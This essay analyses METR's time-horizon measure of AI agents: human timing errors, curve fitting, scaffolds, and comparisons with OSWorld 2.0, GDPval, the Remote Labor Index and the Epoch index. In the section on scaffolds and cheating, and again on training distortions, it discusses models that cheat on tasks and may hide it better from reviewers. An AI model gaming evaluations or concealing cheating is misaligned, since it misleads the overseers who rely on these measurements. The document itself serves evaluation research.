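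The time people take on the same task also varies a lot. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The geometric mean of three successful attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.8 just as often, because the errors partly cancel. For researchers' estimates, which METR uses for 26 of the 31 longest tasks, the factor is about four.

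Random errors in the human times don't fully cancel for the longest tasks, so the best models' horizons are probably too high. A task listed at 25 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated, because the suite has few tasks that really take that long. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how far this raised the horizons, and extrapolated backwards to no error. This suggests that the best models' horizons should be about 30% lower, but anything from no change to 60% lower is plausible. A simpler check, which treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

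Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's method gives a length of 85 minutes, the geometric mean of 60 and 120. If the third person would have finished eventually, the true time for that attempt is more than eight hours, and the geometric mean of all three is at least

$$\sqrt[3]{60 \times 120 \times 480} \approx 151 \text{ minutes}.$$

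Kwa defends leaving failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

ErnestScribbler measured several of these effects in a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals only 14% wider. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, even with perfect data on the agent. Such an error is plausible if METR's contractors were unusually slow or fast for the profession, and timing more contractors from the same group wouldn't reveal it.

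### When a better record lowers the horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent models' 50% horizons. METR fitted each curve by choosing the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that best matched an agent's results, but it also subtracted a penalty of $\beta^2$ from each candidate curve's score. Such penalties can stop a curve from following random noise too closely, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of the data lie to the left of the point where its curve crosses 50%, and flattening the curve moves that point further right. For weak models, flattening tends to move the point left. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

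METR then tested how failures on very short tasks affect the curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve flatter. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A model that stopped making careless mistakes on easy tasks could appear to have become worse at long ones, judged by its 50% horizon.

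For Opus 4.6, other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon may be even less certain, because Jonas Moss (2026) concludes in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the published values are off by an order of magnitude.

### Half an hour that is hardly harder than two minutes

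All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time reduces an agent's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos Preview. For AI number $j$ and a task of human time $t$, their first model is

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t).$$

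Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance of success, $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability, and the function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach amounts to making $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which could bend anywhere but never go down. All 26 AIs share the same $f$ and the same slope $\beta$. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, but these splines did not predict results better than logistic curves with a common slope.

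Their second model uses item response theory and gives every task a difficulty of its own:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

The difficulty $\theta_i$ of task $i$ depends on its human time $T_i$, an adjustment $\xi_{F(i)}$ for its task family, and a deviation $\varepsilon_i$ specific to that task. Two tasks that both take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty if most AIs pass one and fail the other.

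The second model also accounts for how an AI's repeated runs on a task tend to end the same way. If runs were independent, the baseline fit implies that all of an AI's runs on a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agree in 83%. Six runs therefore provide less information than six independent tests would, so the second model gives them less weight.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results for the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. Keeping families together meant that a model couldn't do well just because it had been fitted to a close variant of a task. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of which test the whole curve and two the region around the 50% or 80% horizon, and weighted tasks and families in three ways. Both new models did better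 than logistic curves with a common slope on all twelve combinations of score and weighting. The common-slope curves had done better than METR's original method on eleven.

The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. The three kinds of curve nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch changes the horizons estimated for earlier AIs more than the latest ones.

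It also means equal jumps on METR's plot can represent very different improvements. Suppose each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.1 on the flat stretch (a number invented for illustration) and by 1.75 elsewhere (which matches GPT-5's slope). A tenfold increase in length is 3.32 doublings.

| Tenfold jump in the horizon | Old agent's odds at the new length | Old agent's success rate | Rate it must reach |
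|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | $1/1.1^{3.32} = 0.73$ | 42% | 50% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | $1/1.75^{3.32} = 0.16$ | 13% | 50% |

An agent with a three-minute horizon needs only a small improvement to multiply its horizon by ten, because it already completes 42% of half-hour tasks. A tenfold increase takes a much larger improvement for an agent with a half-hour horizon, which completes only 13% of five-hour tasks.

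Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their second model. After rescaling, the two were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.996$), and the abilities were visibly closer to METR's numbers than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's straight-line method may therefore be measuring each AI's overall ability on the suite and expressing it in minutes. That measure is still useful, but for an AI in the GPT-4 era, the number of minutes isn't quite the length of task the AI can complete.

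### Is the exponential in the models or in the minutes?

*How to game the METR plot* used only each model's overall accuracy, assumed the same slope for all models, and recovered the same exponential trend. A commenter on the post pointed out that the year's gains look modest in accuracy but much larger in time horizon. On METR's combined tasks, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's.

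A METR employee replied that the trend doesn't come from the logistic curve, because a quite different curve also produced exponential growth. The growth is exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, from seconds to many hours, while models' scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. Each extra percentage point therefore multiplies the horizon by about the same factor.

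That doesn't make the trend an artefact, because it depends on longer tasks being harder for models, which METR could have found to be false. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the relationship might hold only among tasks shorter than a minute, but a reader who removed these tasks found almost the same slope. Average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length without them, compared with 7.2 with them. Length explained less of the variation, with $R^2$ falling from 0.83 to 0.51, as one would expect from a narrower range of lengths.

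A doubling of the horizon may not always be the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Benchmark scores have this problem as much as horizons do, so going back to percentages wouldn't solve it. Minutes at least have a meaning outside the benchmark. If an employer wants to know which jobs an agent might finish, the difference between one hour and two is easier to use than the difference between 66% and 70%.

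### Scaffolds, budgets and cheating

A time horizon measures a model together with its scaffold. When METR switched from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
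| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

When METR compared scores with Vivaria and Inspect task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed significant differences, and both did better with Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but that difference could be chance. On the January suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The scaffold therefore seems to matter less than the tasks, at least when METR sets up both versions. But METR tunes the scaffold before its main tests, and an agent with a careless setup could do much worse.

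A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, while AISI deliberately keeps a tight token limit on its shorter cyber tasks, so horizons from the two organizations would be hard to compare even if the tasks were identical.

How reviewers score runs that may have cheated can greatly change the time horizon. Suppose a fifth of GPT-5's successes at every task length were cheats, and reviewers changed them all to failures. Its success rate would then be 50% at the length where the original curve gives 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. This would reduce GPT-5's time horizon from 137 minutes to 73.

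### Why doubling times hold up better

METR measures growth on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is wrong by the same factor $c$, every horizon changes by that factor too, and

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 h + \log_2 c.$$

All the points move up or down by the same distance, so the slope of the line stays the same. An error by a factor of 2.3, for example, is 1.2 doublings. It would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by about eight if they double every seven.

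Errors that grow with task length change the slope, but only slightly over a long period. Suppose that tasks METR lists at length $t$ really take $a\,t^{0.9}$. The longest tasks in the suite are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so METR would be overstating their length by a factor of 2.5 relative to the shortest. The true doubling time would be the measured one divided by 0.9, which is 11% longer. This is why ErnestScribbler's variations changed horizons so much and doubling times so little. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* also recalculated the horizons from local averages, without assuming an overall curve, and got wider intervals but a similar trend.

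Growth rates are much less certain over shorter periods. On the January suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It therefore doubled 2.4 times, or once every 3.7 months. Suppose METR's time estimates are right for the shorter tasks behind the first number but double the true time for the long tasks behind the second. The horizon would then have doubled only 1.4 times, or once every 6.4 months, and most of the apparent acceleration in 2025 would disappear. Kwa credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

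The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Training could distort the trend even if the human times are accurate. If developers put more effort each year into the kinds of tasks that METR uses, horizons on those tasks will grow faster than horizons on other work. A critic argues in a reply published by Transformer, a news site about AI, that similar trends on other benchmarks offer limited reassurance, because many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and developers train for them too. Cheating that reviewers miss would also distort the trend if newer models cheated more often or hid it better.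 The growth rate also depends on how a horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it by comparing models' reliability with people's, which gives much faster growth.

Even when the growth rate is well measured, forecasts depend on the choice of growth model. Moss fitted four models to the January data. All four described the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

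Nguyen and Fithian give another reason the trend could bend even if AIs improve steadily. Their conversion from human time to difficulty is roughly a straight line above 30 minutes, but the data stop at 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly between, say, 40 and 400 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons will rise quickly as models pass through that range, whereas a steep rise in difficulty would make them seem to stall. The new suite from Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks of this length, so a sudden change in its trend could come from the models or from the tasks.

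## Whether length predicts difficulty in other kinds of problem

Until November 2026, METR's tasks came mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scored nearly all of them. A long horizon on such tasks might reflect general problem-solving ability, or skill at a family of tasks that developers find easy to train for. Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures.

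*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) gives a reason to expect that length predicts difficulty in other kinds of problem too. Agents often seemed to have the knowledge and skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together. If so, longer tasks should be harder in any field, because they contain more steps.

The narrower reading rests partly on how developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that METR's tasks are also well defined and self-contained, unlike much of what people do at work. Even within METR's suite,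 human time predicts difficulty unevenly, since Fithian found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

### The same method in other fields

In July 2025, METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in other fields. Horizons grew exponentially in several of them, at rates similar to those in software, but differed greatly in length. Kwa reports in his January 2026 note for METR that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a desktop program, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor visual perception.

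A model with a software horizon of 100 minutes would therefore have a desktop horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes. The gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years of progress if horizons double every four months. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, when its horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours.

Questions about videos didn't fit the method at all, because the length of a video hardly predicted whether a model would answer correctly. This isn't surprising. A person needs two hours to watch a two-hour film, but the question may depend on a single scene. METR's formula still gives a number in such cases, but the number means little. Suppose the slope $\beta$ is only 0.05 and a model answers 55% of questions about ten-minute videos. Its horizon is then

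$$10 \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 550 \text{ minutes}.$$

If the model had answered 52% correctly instead, its horizon would be about 50 minutes. A difference of three percentage points in accuracy would change the horizon by a factor of eleven.

SWE-Lancer is a more awkward case for METR because it consists of software tasks. OpenAI built this benchmark from real freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. Kwa considers price a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with models' success, and he says he still doesn't know why. Perhaps price is a worse stand-in than it seems, since a client may pay extra for an urgent job or offer too little for a difficult bug. Timing people on the same jobs would show whether the prices follow the hours. If they do, SWE-Lancer is a counterexample from METR's own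 field.

### An hour and a half at a desktop

*OSWORLD 2.0* (June 2026) is the successor to the OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must read the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover personal details from an old report. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it should claim.

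The designers rejected tasks that were long only because they repeated something or joined unrelated jobs, a rule much like METR's. If information is missing, the agent can ask a simulated user who knows a limited set of facts. The score is based on an average of 27 checks on the final state of the computer, with an AI judge assessing what a program can't, such as whether an email suits its context.

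Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks but earning 54.8% of the available partial credit. It scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld.

The models completed a smaller share of longer tasks, as METR would expect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, or any task longer than that. But completion rates were much lower than in software. On the curve METR fitted to GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.5, the chance of completing a 45-minute software task is about 71%.

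The designers also compared how hard the tasks were for people and for agents. They called a task hard for people if it took them more than two hours and easy if it took less than 30 minutes. They called a task hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the partial credit, and easy if they averaged more than 70%. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents.

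*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes this to what short tasks demand. In one booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. People do this without thinking. An agent locates the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Agents also can't reliably check an edited video by watching it. The paper concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to general computer use. The time a task takes people predicted how many steps the agents took better than it predicted how well they did.

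This departure from METR's pattern rests on few tasks. If the comparison covers all 108, the published percentages fit only one split, with 9 tasks easy for people, 61 medium and 38 hard. The surprising result about easy tasks would then be that agents found one of the nine easy, four medium and four hard. The much lower success rate at every length is stronger evidence that a software horizon can't simply be applied to desktop work.

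### Messy tasks, and work judged as a whole

Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work appears even within software. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. In their benchmark, a program scores every task, the agent never has to cooperate or compete with another agent, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. The 16 "messiness" factors break these differences down further, and METR gave a messiness score to every task that takes people at least a minute.

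On the messier half of these tasks, none of the models in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, since these tasks most resemble real work. Length may explain part of the low score, if messier tasks also take longer. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks of equal length, which is better evidence that messiness itself matters. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier half had levelled off, so messiness seems to lower the horizon more than it slows the horizon's growth.

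METR scores even the messy tasks in its suite automatically, but a programmer's colleagues want more than code that passes tests. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects and then judged the results as a whole. The agent passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of its work was ready to merge as it stood, because of missing tests, poor documentation or code that didn't meet the project's standards. The study was small and tested only one model, from early 2025, but it shows how much the success rate can depend on the standard for passing, even when the human times for the tasks stay the same.

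Developers have begun to publish results on work their own staff delegate to agents, as in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Success varied widely with the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

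Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal results with METR's. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

Those ratios are uncertain because Naam estimates the METR horizons by converting the models' scores on another index, and 80% horizons are particularly sensitive to the choice of curve. Staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. The gap looks smaller at 50%. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. If the agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, that is roughly a fifteenth of the 40 hours from METR's new suite, which is still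 a gap of nearly four doublings.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues added a few tasks that have no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

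METR rated models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The newer rating seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs were useful. Perhaps a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth running.

The philosophical task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. It comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) and contains 287 argumentative positions with 763 critiques of them, all written by people. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains how to score a model on it. The model reads a position and a critique, then rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including how correct it is and how much of it is dead weight. If the human rater found the critique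 reasonably clear, the model's error is

$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's rating and the person's. Centrality is how much the critique bears on the main claim, and strength is how badly it damages what it attacks.

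Suppose a critique sounds clever but attacks a side issue. A person scores it 0.2 overall, 0.3 for centrality and 0.4 for strength, while the model scores it 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If they agree on everything else, the model's error is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (0.72 - 0.12) = 0.37$, where 0 means perfect agreement.

Reading and rating one critique probably takes a person a few minutes. Models that complete week-long programming tasks can therefore do worse than people on a philosophical task hundreds of times shorter. However, the score depends on whose judgment counts as correct. Thoughtful people disagree about arguments, so a model could lose points for a rating that other philosophers would defend.

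It would be hard to draw a trend from these results. METR has only a few such tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Witkin's case and Kwa's answers

Witkin thinks METR's graph should be abandoned. METR didn't comment on his essay before publication. In a January note, Kwa doesn't name Witkin but responds to critics in general and discusses many of the same issues.

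Kwa and Witkin largely agree on realism. Kwa writes that METR's tasks need little background knowledge, are well defined and aren't very messy. He adds that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Witkin objects to METR's phrase "length of tasks AI agents can complete", and by Kwa's own account the phrase overstates what agents can do.

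Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 paper and found that 11 had public solutions, while another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. He concludes that nearly two thirds of the HCAST tasks carried some risk of contamination. His estimate treats every family as having the same number of tasks, and a risk of contamination doesn't mean that a model memorized anything. Kwa's note has no direct answer to this concern. METR's later check eases it for most models, since leaving out the public tasks made little difference to their results, but it did make a difference for Opus 4.6.

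Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. METR recruited most of its testers through its employees' professional networks, and it had about three successful attempts per HCAST task. Witkin calls this sample far too small and biased to show how long tasks take "humans". He is right to object to that word, since METR deliberately hired skilled professionals. Kwa argues that random errors in the times had minimal impact on the results, but a bias shared by all the testers wouldn't average out.

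Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Witkin points out that people who didn't expect to be fastest earned more by working slowly. For a tester on $75 an hour, the success bonus on a task that takes two hours on average is $75 (half the hourly rate times the average time), however long the tester takes. Stretching the task from two hours to four would add $150 in wages.

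But this assumes that the tester had nothing else to do. If a second task of the same kind were available, a tester who finished both in four hours would earn $450, while one who spent all four hours on a single task would earn $375. The incentive to go slowly therefore depends on how much work METR had to offer. Kwa doesn't discuss pay in the note.

METR's own observations give Witkin better evidence that the times are too long. Researchers who watched recordings of 50 attempts found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Across all the tasks, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they would have known if they did this work every day. Contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers. Witkin concludes from all this that METR's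 horizons overstate what models can do. That follows only if agents should be compared with experts who know the project rather than with newcomers.

Defenders of the graph often reply that the trend would hold even if all the times were wrong. Witkin answers that the errors aren't uniform. Experts might save little time on a one-minute task but a lot on a long one, and correcting for this would make the trend much shallower.

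Even a large error of this kind would have only a moderate effect, because METR's tasks vary so widely in length. If experts needed the same time for the shortest tasks but only a tenth of the time for the longest, with proportional savings in between, the doubling time would grow by a third, from seven months to a little over nine.

Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. He expects intervals for those times to be enormous and says METR's data don't allow a proper calculation. The later reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports him on single models' horizons, because it found that an error shared by all the human times could more than double or halve them. It doesn't support him on the doubling time, which barely changed.

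A reader who commented on the essay agreed with many of its criticisms but not with its conclusion. The reader argued that the graph clearly contains some information and that critics should predict where its trend will and won't hold. Some commentators had predicted that the exponential trend wouldn't extend beyond software, but METR's study of other fields suggests that horizons are growing exponentially there too. The study also found horizons up to 100 times shorter in one of those fields, so it would still be a mistake to extrapolate a date for all office work from the software trend.

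### Work, insight and memory

Longer tasks usually involve more work, need deeper insight, and require the solver to remember more and adapt more often. If all of these increase together, the time a human takes will predict whether an agent succeeds, but it won't show which one the agent can't handle. Some recent tests separate these demands.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. These tasks involve a lot of work, but the original program defines what the new one should do. In the same report, METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. Designing an AI evaluation also depends on judgment. A person could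 describe a poor one in an afternoon, and three more weeks of work wouldn't help without a better idea.

The same contrast can appear within one model. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

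Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks depend mostly on memory and adaptation. In one, the agent is reading a purchase request when a chat message changes one of the rules, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. Neither mistake came from a hard step. A person would need perhaps a minute to read the extra messages, so they add little to the task's human time, but they make the agent's earlier plan wrong. Agents in these tests spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors or repairing them.

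Length can be a misleading measure of difficulty when a task depends on insight. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 35 years, but that does not mean the models have a task horizon of decades.

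Suppose mathematicians had spent 40,000 hours on the conjecture, the equivalent of one person working full-time for 20 years. That is a thousand times GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, or ten doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models wouldn't reach such a horizon for another three years. If Astra's success fell with length as slowly as GPT-5's did, its odds on a task of 40,000 hours would be

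$$\left(\frac{40}{40{,}000}\right)^{0.81} \approx \frac{1}{270}.$$

But METR uses the times of people who succeeded, and nobody had proved this conjecture, so the 40,000 hours aren't a human time in METR's sense. Most of those hours would have gone into approaches that failed, often with different people working at the same time. If someone had started with the right idea, writing out the proof might have taken months. So the problem could count as hundreds of hours long or tens of thousands, depending on whether the total includes the search for the idea.

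The conjecture is also the kind of problem on which models have improved fastest. One day after the models found the proof, there was a version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When checking is that reliable, a model can try many ideas and discard the wrong ones, whereas a researcher choosing what to study next may wait years to learn whether the choice was good.

Finally, a horizon is based on a success rate, which can't be worked out from one proof. If the models had tried 270 problems of this size and solved only this one, the result would be about what the curve predicts for a 40-hour horizon. If they had solved half of them, it would be reasonable to say they had a horizon of decades.

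## Step counts and horizons beside other measures of agents

Most measures of agents ignore task length. The simplest is the share of tasks an agent completes. An evaluator needs only a set of tasks and a way to check the results, and doesn't have to time people or decide what counts as a step. But the score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. An agent that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones scores 50% on an even mix, and 74% if 80% of the tasks are easy.

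A success rate also stops being useful once models approach 100%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A better model could gain only two points on the first and none on the second. A success rate doesn't show how long the work took, either. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The scores show the seven-point gain but not the fall of almost half in time per task.

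### An index without an everyday unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids a fixed ceiling by putting benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, the method is similar to item response theory, here with whole benchmarks in place of single test items. The formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

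where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Unlike METR, which uses human time, Epoch takes difficulty from the models' own scores.

Suppose $\alpha_b$ is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scored 82% on the easier benchmark and 18% on the harder one. That model is 1.5 units above the first and 1.5 below the second, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. Model A was tested only on the easier benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark. Model B was tested only on the harder one and scored 27%, which puts it one unit below. B is therefore one unit ahead of A, although B has the lower percentage and the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

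The units of Epoch's index have no meaning outside it. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index was new and 150 later, because Epoch changed the scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, but a reader has to go back to the benchmarks to find out what a model with that score can do. The same model can also have more than one score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166.

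Some of the ceiling problem also remains. By the formula, a model that scores 100% is infinitely far above the benchmark, so Epoch has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. In the example, a replacement score of 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better estimates of uncertainty, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice of replacement score still affects the results.

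### As good as a professional, 71% or 2.5% of the time

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, compares agents' finished work with that of professionals. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include producing legal documents, slides and spreadsheets. Experts in the same occupation choose the better piece of work without knowing which is the agent's. The score is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

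The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses a similar standard. Reviewers compare an agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and the project counts as automated if a client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%.

Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of work. GDPval's tasks mostly produce documents, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, floor plans, animation and audio. The index's 240 projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). A headline figure for how often AI matches professionals therefore means little without a description of the work.

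SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks GDPval should not have chosen fields by their share of the economy, because AI's value is concentrated in a few of them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% at the launch of the firm's own benchmark, which has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports Remote Labor Index scores from July 2026 of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Less than a year earlier, the best score was 2.5%. Part of this increase comes from better scaffolds, which included a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5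 amounts to five projects out of 240, which could easily be due to chance.

The projects also come with human completion times, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. If Fable 5's success fell with length as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, and it completed 15.8% of projects of median length, it would complete about 36% of three-hour projects and 6% of 46-hour ones. A difference that large should be visible even with few successes. Agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Because this comparison mixes fields such as animation and data analysis, length might still predict success within a single field, but a single time horizon for all these projects would be nearly meaningless.

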